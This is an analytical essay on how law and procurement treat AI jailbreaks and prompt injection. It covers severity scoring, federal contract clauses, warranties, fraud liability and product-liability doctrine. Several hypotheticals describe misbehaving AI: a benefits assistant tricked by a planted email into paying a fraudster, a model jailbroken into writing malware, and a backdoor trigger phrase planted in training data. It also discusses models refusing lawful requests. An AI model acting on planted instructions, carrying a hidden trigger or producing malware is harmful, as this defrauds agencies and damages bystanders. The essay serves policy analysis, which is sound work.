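It would be strange for a product's defectiveness to depend on what its competitors sell. In case B, the bug that lets an attacker into the benefits agency's payment records is still a bug even if rival assistants have worse ones. Under the CJS scale, however, a competitor could lower the rating of a Fable 5 jailbreak from serious to informational by releasing an equally capable model with no safeguards. Scores can also rise without any change to the product, since publishing a confidential technique makes it easier to discover.

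This dependence makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, because withdrawing a model does little to stop attackers who can switch to another that is just as useful. The official who spoke to Axios made a similar comparison when exempting models below Mythos's level. The government looked at how far the model exceeded its competitors, while Anthropic looks at how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what those competitors allow.

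The comparison is much less suitable for deciding who pays for an injury. In case D, a caseworker talks the assistant into writing malware and wrecks a stranger's computer with it. If a free model could have written the same malware, the jailbreak has no capability gain and scores CJS-0, even though Anthropic prohibits malware outright and the stranger's computer is just as badly damaged. The availability of other tools may bear on whether better safeguards would have prevented the harm, but a low score is not enough to determine this for a particular caseworker, who may not have known how to use anything else.

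The scale also leaves out what a persuaded model has the power to do. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses very different risks in a customer service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's live systems. In case C, the outsider who emails the benefits assistant gains the use of the agency's payment account but no technical expertise, so a scale built around offensive cyber skills would not count this loss. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover ordinary fraud either.

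Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has replaced federal repair deadlines based on CVSS scores with a method that considers the circumstances, because CVSS does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. A procurement contract that required suppliers to fix every jailbreak above CJS-2, and ignored everything below it, would repeat the mistake of relying on a score alone.

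### Who sets the score

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale on which the finding that shut down its product would probably score close to zero. That does not make capability gain a bad measure, and the company's partners include Amazon, which reported the bypass. But all the named partners sell AI models or access to them, and would benefit if governments treated most jailbreaks as minor. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a related problem. Gleave, who wrote it, leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and reports that these developers listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

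Resilient Cyber recommends moving the work to a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. OWASP is developing its own scoring system, AIVSS, which covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The recommendation comes from a founding member of AIVSS, who therefore has an interest in it. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented there, but so are public bodies such as NIST and CISA, which would make it harder for developers to set the terms alone.

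In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum is an association of AI developers that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so the proposal has wider industry backing but the same conflict of interest.

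No government appears to have adopted either system as a threshold for action. In August, the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A developer that rates a new jailbreak CJS-1 therefore cannot tell from any public rule whether officials would let its model stay on sale.

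## What the buyer was promised: contract terms, warranties and safety claims

A buyer can set its own threshold in the contract without waiting for governments to agree on a severity scale. A product is nonconforming if it falls short of what its supplier promised, however good or bad it is compared with other products. Suppose the integrator promised the benefits agency that its assistant would never pay a new account without a caseworker's approval. When an outsider's email gets the assistant to make such a payment without approval in case C, the agency only has to show the promise and the payment. It does not have to establish whether persuadability is a vulnerability, a supply chain risk or a design defect. The hard part is finding a relevant promise, because a contract drafted for ordinary software is unlikely to mention persuasion.

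### Inspection, latent defects and the commercial warranty

American federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which supplies standard contract clauses. Under the usual clause for fixed-price supplies, the government may inspect deliveries and reject anything that does not conform to the contract. Acceptance normally ends that right, except in cases of fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and latent defects. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed.

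The backdoor in case A is a good example, because no reasonable inspector would think to type the secret phrase. Case C is harder for the agency, because planted text is well known to be able to mislead models, and the agency could have tested the assistant on a few hundred fraudulent emails before accepting it. The supplier would argue that the agency could have discovered whatever that test would have shown. Even if the fraudster used a technique unknown at the time, the agency would still need a contract requirement that the assistant failed to meet.

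For commercial products, agencies use a shorter set of terms. In their long-standing form, the contractor warrants that the items are merchantable and fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. The agency can demand repair or replacement if it acts within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, the defect. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, began using overhauled text for this part of the FAR in November 2025 and has since amended it, so an agency should check the wording in its own contract.

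This warranty could help in case C. If the contract describes an assistant that reads the public's email and makes payments, coping with dishonest email is part of its purpose. An assistant that paid most strangers with a plausible story would not be fit for that purpose, but the warranty sets no failure rate at which an assistant becomes unfit. The same terms also exclude consequential damages, which are losses that a defect causes beyond the value of the defective item, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. The stolen housing money is probably a loss of this kind. If it is, the agency could have the assistant repaired but could not recover the money without such a warranty.

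### Which AI purchasing rules mention persuasion

Newer rules deal with AI specifically. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has issued two memoranda on buying AI, Congress added security provisions to the defence authorisation act for 2026, and GSA has written a contract clause.

| Rule | Status | Treatment of adversarial prompting |
|---|---|---|
| FAR inspection and warranty clauses | In force, with overhauled text | None |
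| OMB memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | In force | Sets no test or pass rate |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | In force | Sets no test or pass rate |
| Defence authorisation act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Law since December 2025 | Names prompt injection and jailbreaks as threats, but sets no pass rate |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Effective 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow | Lets the government test for "safety" and other factors it chooses |

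The first OMB memorandum covers AI purchasing in general, and the second carries out a 2025 executive order against ideological bias in models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the second memorandum as imposing transparency, documentation and disclosure obligations on contractors. The required documents may show a buyer which safeguards a model has, but the buyer still has to test the safeguards to learn how well they work.

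The defence act is more direct. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security that must address threats including prompt injection and jailbreaks. Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that supply AI to the Department, covering adversarial tampering among other risks. The Department must add this framework to its procurement rules, and Congress asked for a progress report by June 2026. Until a contract includes the framework, the contractor owes only what the contract already requires. Once it is included, ignoring it is a breach even if nobody has ever fooled the contractor's model.

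GSA's clause went through two drafts. The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, but it let the government run its own automated benchmarks on a system as deployed for government users. The final clause keeps this right. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend the model's use at any time. An agency could therefore test the benefits assistant with a batch of fraudulent emails and suspend its use if it paid out.

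However, the contractor would not know in advance how many payments were too many. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection to the phrase about ideological content. She argues in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that contractors and the reasonably educated public should be able to understand what the government requires. A contractor would find "safety" just as hard to apply without a number.

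The final clause also requires contractors to report, within seven days of identifying it, any material change that weakens a model's guardrails or behavioural constraints. A newly discovered jailbreak would probably not trigger this duty, because the product itself has not changed. The duty also does not help a buyer whose model was easy to persuade from the start. Both drafts had a separate requirement that contractors report security incidents within 72 hours. The statutory definition of an incident includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies, so this requirement covered such failures better once they caused harm. It would cover the theft in case C and probably the caseworker's malware in case D.

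The agency's contract is with the integrator, which may have little control over the developer's model. In March, GSA proposed making the contractor responsible for every AI provider's compliance, but the final clause is milder. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must make its best efforts to vet subcontractors, pass the clause on to those that handle government data, and document what it did. If the agency ends the contract for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the affected order. Money paid to a fraudster is not a decommissioning cost, so the agency would need another contract term to recover it.

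### When refusing is the breach

A buyer may also want a promise that the model will not refuse. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth instructed the Department of War to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. A military that depends on a model has good reason to worry that its supplier's policies will block a lawful task at a bad moment. In response, Anthropic partly cited reliability, arguing that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare and that the company knew how its models fail.

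GSA's March draft, which came soon after that dispute, would have extended the idea to civilian purchasing. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited a system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It explicitly did not require retraining a model or altering its weights, so a supplier could apparently have complied by removing classifiers and restrictive system prompts while leaving the model's trained refusals in place. But classifiers are meant to catch what refusal training misses, so removing them would have made the product easier to persuade.

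Security reviewers, by contrast, count compliance with malicious requests as a failure, as CAISI did when it tested DeepSeek's models. A supplier with both kinds of customer could therefore fail one of the tests whether its model refuses a request or grants it.

Refusing would have met both standards in case D, where the caseworker talks the assistant into writing malware and wrecks a stranger's computer. The attack is a crime and serves no government purpose, so the assistant could have refused without breaching an "any lawful use" term. A security reviewer would count its compliance as a failure. The standards conflict when a member of the agency's security team asks for nearly the same program to test the agency's own network. That request is lawful, and under the March draft a refusal based on the developer's policy would have been a breach. The model may receive two almost identical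 requests and have no way to verify either person's purpose. A supplier would therefore have reason to loosen its filter to avoid contract claims and to tighten it to pass a security review.

The advocacy group ARI expressed "grave concerns" about the draft in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), citing the irrevocable licence among other terms. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed the irrevocable licence and the ban on refusals in June. The replacement licence covered only the contract's purposes and scope of work, and only the commercially available features needed for them.

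This limit largely resolves the conflict at the benefits agency. Writing programs falls outside a housing benefit contract, so the integrator can block all program code without breaking a promise, and the caseworker gets no malware. The agency can buy its security team separate access to a less restricted model. The limit helps less when a department buys a general assistant for all its staff, because almost any lawful request may then be within scope. GSA's revision also did not change Hegseth's instruction to his own department.

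Contractors still worry about models refusing requests. Pullin and colleagues advise them to document each time a model declines a query relevant to government work, as evidence of the technical constraints they faced. A record of requests the model granted but should have declined would be equally useful to an agency, though contractors have much less reason to volunteer it.

### Private buyers and disclaimers

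When a merchant sells goods in the United States, state law based on the Uniform Commercial Code normally implies a promise that the goods are merchantable. This means they must be fit for their ordinary purposes and pass without objection in the trade. Courts have often applied these rules to packaged software, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, so the implied promise may not cover it.

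Where the promise applies, ordinary persuadability is a weak claim under the trade standard, because every general-purpose model has it. But if a model is far more persuadable than its competitors, a buyer could use the gap as evidence that the product falls below what the trade accepts. CAISI measured such a gap between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and American models. R1-0528 is free to download, however, so there may have been no sale, and the buyer would need a claim against whoever sold a product built on it.

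Sellers can also disclaim the implied warranty, usually with a conspicuous statement that mentions merchantability or with words such as "as is". A business that clicks through a developer's standard terms may therefore have no implied warranty. Federal buyers are better protected because GSA's clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

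### When a safety claim becomes a promise

A seller can make an express warranty without using the word "warranty". Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a statement of fact or a promise about the goods creates an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, but the seller's opinion or general praise does not. "Extraordinarily strong safeguards" is probably praise, whereas "blocks 99 percent of the attacks in this test" is a factual claim that a buyer can check.

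Anthropic says its repaired Fable 5 classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, a statement that falls between these examples. If a supplier put that statement in a sales proposal and a buyer relied on it, the supplier would probably have warranted resistance to that technique, but not to jailbreaks in general. A buyer who lost money to a different technique would have no claim under that warranty.

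A disclaimer generally cannot cancel an express warranty that it contradicts. But many written contracts state that they contain the whole agreement, which can prevent a buyer from relying on a blog post or a salesperson's assurance. A buyer who chooses a model for its published test results should therefore have them written into the contract. A seller can also protect itself by being candid about its product's limits. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, so a customer would find it hard to argue that the company had promised immunity.

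A false promise to a federal agency can have much more serious consequences under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government payment or makes a false statement material to one. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. The Justice Department already applies the Act to computer security. Alston & Bird's list of recent cases includes a settlement with the company LOGZONE over cybersecurity deficiencies.

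Suppose the integrator reports that its assistant resisted 299 of 300 fraudulent emails, but doesn't disclose that it left out 40 others that had fooled the assistant. If it won the contract because of that figure, the agency would have a good case. If the integrator reported an honest result and a fraudster later found a better email, the agency would not have a good case, because the statement was true at the time. The documents that GSA's clause requires, such as attestations from subcontractors, add more statements that could turn out to be false.

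The falsehood must also be material. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this requirement demanding and said that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. Agencies already know that users can persuade the models they buy. A contractor would therefore probably escape liability for failing to mention this general weakness, but probably not for inventing a test result that decided the award.

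The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims even where there is no contract. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. An advertisement that a chatbot "stops 99 percent of jailbreaks" could be deceptive if the company had tested only one published technique, even if the figure was accurate for that technique.

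In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry that began in the summer. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiry shows that the FTC considers safeguards a possible consumer protection issue. But a subpoena is a request for evidence, and the FTC has not announced any finding that either company misled anyone.

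### A clause for the benefits assistant

With a specific enough clause, the agency in case C would not have to search advertisements for a promise. It might read:

1. Before acceptance, the agency will test the assistant, as configured for its caseworkers, in 300 scenarios that it keeps secret from the supplier. In each one, an outsider uses email to seek a payment to an account that is not on the claimant's record.
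2. The tester may send ten emails in each scenario, and may reword each one after seeing how the assistant responded to the last.
3. The assistant fails a scenario if it pays the outsider or records the new account as verified. It passes the test if it fails no more than three scenarios.
4. The assistant must also complete at least 285 of 300 genuine account changes within one working day, including any check by telephone.
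5. The supplier will give the agency 30 days' access to a new model version before switching to it. The agency will repeat the test after any change to the model, system prompt, filters or payment tools.
6. If the assistant fails or a retest is overdue, a caseworker must approve every payment to a new account. The supplier will reimburse any payment that an outsider obtains because the assistant bypassed this approval.

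The fourth term stops the supplier from passing the test by blocking everything. The supplier may use a better model, a stricter filter or a telephone check, because the test measures what happens to the money. Zava points out that results from a separate copy of the model do not show how the service the business uses will behave, and testing the whole assistant avoids this problem.

Three failures in 300 is 1 percent, but passing does not prove that the true failure rate is that low. If the scenarios are a fair sample and their outcomes are independent, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would pass about 93 percent of the time. With a rate of 1 percent it would pass about 65 percent of the time, and with a rate of 3 percent, about 2 percent. The test is therefore good at catching weak products, but it cannot reliably distinguish a fairly good one from a very good one. An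 agency that needed finer distinctions would have to pay for more scenarios.

The supplier has promised a rate, so one fraudulent payment does not show a breach. An assistant that passed every test could still pay a fraudster the next day, and the agency would bear the loss. To be covered for each payment, the agency needs an absolute promise, for example that no money will go to a new account until a caseworker has telephoned the claimant. Ordinary software can enforce that rule, so a supplier can safely promise it, even though no supplier could safely promise that its model will never act on a false email.

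The retest may be hard to arrange if the integrator does not control the underlying model. GSA's clause has a similar 30-day window for major versions and a 15-day window for minor ones, but the contractor only has to make reasonable efforts to provide them. According to Zava, when another company decides to retire a model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. To address this, the sixth term in the sample clause requires a caseworker's approval until the agency has tested the new version.

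If a payment is disputed, the agency will also need records of what the assistant read and did. GSA's clause requires a summary of an agent's recorded intermediate actions, which it describes as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". But the agency only has to prove that the assistant opened the fraudster's email, skipped the approval step and sent the money, and the summary could still show this.

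The sample clause would miss an attacker who is more persistent than the tester or who hides instructions in an attachment. It would also miss an email that gets the assistant to disclose claimants' files without making a payment, and it is very unlikely to reveal the secret phrase in case A. It does not test for case D, so the agency would need a separate term that blocks program code. Even then, the stranger whose computer the caseworker wrecked would have no promise to enforce, because the stranger never bought anything from the integrator.

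## Design defect in American product liability

American product liability law, which is mostly state law, may still help the stranger in case D. It lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker even if they didn't buy the product and had no contract with the maker. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this rule to the arrival of the car. Before the New York case of MacPherson v. Buick, only the dealer could sue the manufacturer over a faulty car. Afterwards, the driver or an injured pedestrian could sue too. The stranger would still have to show that the model is a product, that its persuadability is a defect, and that the defect caused an injury the law compensates.

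### Is a model a product?

Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable despite taking all reasonable care. Courts developed the rule for physical goods such as cars and water heaters, and have generally refused to extend it to ideas and information. Sharkey recounts that a federal appeals court rejected a claim over *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after readers fell severely ill from eating mushrooms they had picked. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products.

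The leading ruling on chatbots is Garcia v. Character Technologies, from May 2025. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her teenage son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, which played fictional characters. The company argued that its app was a service. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that although the conversations may have done the harm, the alleged design defects made them possible.

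This distinction helps claimants who complain about weak safeguards, because a missing classifier or payment limit is a design choice. It helps in case C, where an outsider's email gets the benefits assistant to make a payment, because a payment is not expression. The malware in case D is text, but it is also a working program. A claim over a poison recipe would be harder, because the developer could compare the recipe to the mushroom book. The claimant would answer that her complaint was about the missing filter. Some judges may not accept that answer, because a lawyer can redescribe almost any complaint about words as a complaint about a missing filter.

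Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* says the question of product status "remained open" when Garcia's claims went forward. Conway's order is more definite, but she was ruling on a motion to dismiss and so assumed the allegations were true. The case settled before any court tested them. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reads the order as extending to chatbots the approach a California federal court took to social media, which was to ask whether each disputed feature was a product.

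Later cases have not settled the matter. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media. California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together a group of suits against OpenAI in February, but the order was only procedural. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in those cases, according to a National Law Review article. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has also told a federal court in Florida, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. The San Francisco litigation was still going on at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing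 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

Sharkey would have courts treat software as a product if a company mass-produces it and exposes many people to the same risk, whether or not it is tangible. She compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to off-the-shelf goods, while an agent trained on one law firm's work may be more like a service. Under this test, the general model behind the benefits assistant is probably a product, but the assistant might not be if the integrator built it for one agency. In that case, the stranger could bring a strict liability claim against the developer but not the integrator, which is awkward because the integrator could have prevented the malware at lower cost.

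The developer's liability also depends on the rules for component makers. Conway let a claim proceed against Google, which had allegedly supplied the technology underlying the chatbots. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. A developer that only rents out access to its model would face the first kind of claim. If its engineers helped connect the model to the agency's payment system, it could also face the second.

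### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI systems are products for claims brought under it. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a "covered product" as an artificial intelligence system. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* lists four grounds on which a developer would be liable:

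1. negligent design
2. negligent instructions or warnings
3. breach of an express warranty
4. strict liability for a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous in reasonably foreseeable use or misuse

A claimant who relied on negligent design would have to prove that, when the developer sold or distributed the system, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. According to the bill text on Congress.wiki, the claimant would not have to prove this if the design were "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not expressly define that phrase. The phrase might cover an assistant that pays anyone who asks, but it would be hard to apply to a model that resists experts for six hours.

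The bill would also let a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the harm is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This could help a claimant who cannot inspect the model. But a developer would reply that a successful jailbreak ordinarily results from a determined attacker's efforts, and that even the best available models are sometimes jailbroken.

Hawley has since proposed a more direct rule for cases like D. In October 2026, he and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Its prospects are uncertain. Hawley's call for AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

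### Could a jailbroken answer be a manufacturing defect?

American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. It has a design defect if the design is unreasonably dangerous even when the maker follows it exactly. It is defective for failure to warn if the maker did not tell users about a risk that was not obvious.

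A manufacturing defect is the easiest of these for a claimant to prove, because the maker's care is irrelevant and the claimant doesn't have to propose a better design. A claimant might therefore argue that a jailbroken answer is a manufacturing defect. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and a model that writes malware for a criminal departs from those documents. California's definition gives this argument some support, because it covers a product that differs from the maker's "intended result" as well as one that differs from other units of the same line.

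The usual reply, which is good but incomplete, is that every copy of a model behaves alike. A prompt that defeats one copy will work about as well on all the others, whereas the cracked bottle differs from the other bottles on the shelf. But identical units can all depart from the blueprint, as they would if a factory used the wrong alloy for a whole year's production.

A model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Meincke and colleagues deliberately tested requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes granted. But the developer distributes a model rather than individual answers, and every copy has the same tendency to give in. If each answer were a separate product, the harmful ones might look like manufacturing defects, such as cracks in individual bottles.

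A better reply is that a published specification, unlike a blueprint, states an aim rather than how to build the product. Carmakers intend their cars not to roll over in gentle turns. If falling short of that intention were a manufacturing defect, every design defect would become a manufacturing defect, and claimants would never have to show that a safer design was possible. Developers would also face more liability for publishing ambitious specifications. A developer that promised to refuse fewer requests would have fewer manufacturing defects, even if its model did more harm.

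Claimants do not seem to be relying on a manufacturing defect theory. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over the death of a ChatGPT user, pleads design defect and failure to warn, each as both strict liability and negligence, but does not plead a manufacturing defect.

Some AI failures do fit the category. If a classifier failed to load on one of the integrator's servers, users of that server would get a different product from everyone else. Case A, in which an insider plants a secret phrase in the training data, resembles the year of wrong alloy because every copy contains the backdoor, but the developer never chose to include it.

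### The risk-utility test

Persuadability is therefore best treated as a possible design defect. Sharkey reports that most courts now judge designs by some form of risk-utility test, which compares a design's dangers with its benefits. The 1998 Restatement, an influential but non-binding summary of the law, also requires the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey says courts have not widely adopted this as a strict requirement. Even so, a claimant who cannot describe a better design will struggle to show that the existing one was unreasonable.

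In case D the stranger would start by naming a specific change to the product. Against the integrator, she could say that a housing benefit assistant should block all program code. She would then show that the change was feasible when the integrator supplied the assistant, would probably have prevented her loss, and would have cost little. Since people claiming housing benefit have no use for program code, she would have a good argument that the design was defective.

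The same change would be unreasonable for the developer, because many of its customers are programmers. The stranger would need to propose a different alternative, such as a better classifier or the training methods of a rival whose model is harder to break. She would also need evidence that the alternative would have stopped this caseworker. If experts took seven hours to break the rival's model and ten minutes to break the developer's, that would be persuasive evidence if the caseworker had used a simple trick, but less so if he had kept trying for weeks.

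According to another article in the National Law Review, developers may object that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, so it may be impossible to say which part of the design was at fault. This is a difficulty for a claimant who criticises the model's training, but a claimant can avoid it by comparing whole systems. If a model with a certain filter refuses the caseworker's request and the same model without it complies, a jury can assess the missing filter without knowing how the model works inside.

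In a hypothetical case, a developer faces a 10 percent chance each year that someone will use its model to cause a $50 million loss. A filter would cut that chance to 4 percent. The expected annual loss (probability times size) would fall from $5 million to $2 million, a saving of $3 million. The filter costs $800,000 a year to run, but it also wrongly blocks 100,000 legitimate requests, so whether it is worth having depends on the value of those requests.

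| Yearly figures | Each lost request worth $12 | Each lost request worth $32 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the filter | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Lost legitimate use | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Total cost | $2 million | $4 million |
| Expected harm avoided | $3 million | $3 million |
| Is leaving the filter out reasonable? | No | Yes |

The filter, the attackers and the potential victims are the same in both columns. Only the value of a blocked request differs, and the result changes when that value crosses $22. A court that counted only the filter's running cost would find the design defective in both cases. Developers therefore have good reason to measure false refusals, and a claimant who proposes a stricter filter will need the same figures.

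The other inputs are uncertain too. If the chance of a loss without the filter were 7 percent instead of 10, the filter would save only $1.5 million and would not be worth $2 million. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a rare disaster that precisely, so expert witnesses could honestly reach opposite conclusions. A court must also judge each further precaution separately. A second filter that cut the chance from 4 to 3 percent would save $500,000 a year, so spending more than that on it would not be justified, however well the first filter worked.

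The alternative must also have been feasible at the time, and models change quickly. Anthropic trained its new Fable 5 classifier within about two weeks of learning of Amazon's technique, which suggests that something similar was feasible before release, if anyone had known what to look for. To avoid discouraging companies from fixing their products, federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a repair made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective. She can still use it to show that a better design was feasible if the developer denies this.

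### What users expect

Under an older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Sharkey explains that the 1965 Restatement applied this consumer expectations test to defective products in general, at a time when most cases concerned manufacturing defects. Many courts have since moved to risk-utility for design defects, but the older test survives in Florida and California, where much of the chatbot litigation is taking place. Florida's Supreme Court has refused to require claimants to prove an alternative design. California lets claimants use either test. Under its risk-utility test, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. For negligent design claims, the AI LEAD Act would therefore require claimants to prove more than these states do now.

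*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the family in Raine v. OpenAI, one of the coordinated California cases, argues that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This test appeals to claimants because they do not have to quantify lost requests or explain how a filter works. But California allows it only for products about which people have definite expectations from ordinary experience. Most people expect a benefits assistant not to send their money to a stranger, but they probably have no settled view of how many hours a model should withstand an expert's attempts to manipulate it.

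Developers can also influence what people expect. A buyer who has read OpenAI's admission about prompt injection can't reasonably expect perfect resistance to it. But if such statements alone determined whether a product was defective, an industry could avoid any finding of defect by disclosing its products' weaknesses.

A general warning such as "No model is jailbreak-proof" gives buyers no information about how weak a particular product is. It is equally true of DeepSeek's R1-0528 and of the American models that did far better in CAISI's test. A buyer who had read the warning would have less reason to expect that a model will never fail, but could still expect it to resist about as well as its competitors and be surprised by one as weak as R1-0528.

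The stranger in case D may never have read a warning and could not have acted on one. Florida and California both let bystanders bring strict liability claims, and California's Supreme Court reasoned in 1969 that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. It would be odd to reduce that protection because of a notice only the buyer saw. Under the 1998 Restatement, a warning also does not excuse a maker from adopting a safer design when one is reasonably available.

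A warning that planted text may cause unauthorised payments could help the agency in case C by giving it a reason to require a caseworker's approval. If the integrator gave no such warning, the agency might claim a failure to warn. But Conway's order notes that in Florida such a claim fails if the claimant already knew of the risk or did not read the maker's warnings. An agency that employs security staff would have trouble arguing that it did not know about prompt injection.

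### Products that could be hacked but had not been

Suppose the agency reads about a new jailbreak and wants compensation before anyone has used it. Courts have rejected similar claims about cars and hotel locks.

In Cahen v. Toyota, drivers sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors, alleging that hackers could take over the computers that control their cars' steering and brakes. They did not claim that anyone had hacked their cars. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2015, and an appeals court agreed two years later. The drivers had argued that they paid too much for insecure cars, but the appeals court noted that they had not cited recalls or falling resale prices to show an effect on their cars' value.

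Flynn v. FCA began after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet in 2015 while a journalist was driving it. The manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software. Owners sued, again claiming that they had overpaid. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against them because they had produced no evidence of the overpayment after the manufacturer challenged that claim.

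In U.S. Hotel v. Onity, hotel owners sued the maker of their electronic door locks after a researcher showed that a cheap homemade device could open them. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the claim in 2014 because the owners' locks still worked and the harm they feared depended on burglaries that might never happen.

These courts found the possibility that a criminal might someday exploit a weakness too speculative to support a lawsuit, without deciding that the products were secure. Federal courts can hear a case only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury or faces one that is imminent. In 2021 the Supreme Court made such suits harder by holding that a risk of future harm alone cannot support a claim for damages. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, but state product liability law also generally requires an actual injury.

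Persuadability differs from these weaknesses in ways that could help a claimant. Few criminals knew how to hack a Jeep, but anyone can email a benefits agency. An agency that receives fraudulent messages every week could more plausibly argue that its danger is imminent. That argument might support an order requiring the integrator to improve the assistant, but probably not damages. The agency would find overpayment at least as hard to prove as the drivers did, because access to a hosted model has no resale price that could fall when a jailbreak becomes public.

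The theft in case C clearly caused the agency a loss, but most states do not let a buyer recover purely financial losses through product liability, leaving them to contract law. The agency lost money but suffered no physical damage to its property, so it will usually have to rely on what the integrator promised. The stranger in case D is better placed because she lost a computer. If the malware had only erased her files, she might have to argue that data counts as property.

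### Product liability or negligence?

Sharkey thinks product liability suits AI well because it focuses on defects in the product rather than on the developer's often opaque practices, and because it has adapted to new technologies before. She compares AI to prescription drugs, whose dangers may emerge only when a large and varied population uses them. Lawsuits expose these dangers and encourage makers to keep testing, and regulators can then use what the makers learn. She argues that developers cannot test a model before release and then ignore risks that appear in use. She would place liability on the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply.

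Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for liability. Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it applies to conduct of any kind, so nobody has to decide whether a model is a product. The social media verdict in California shows the practical advantage, because the claimant won on negligence in a court that would not extend product liability.

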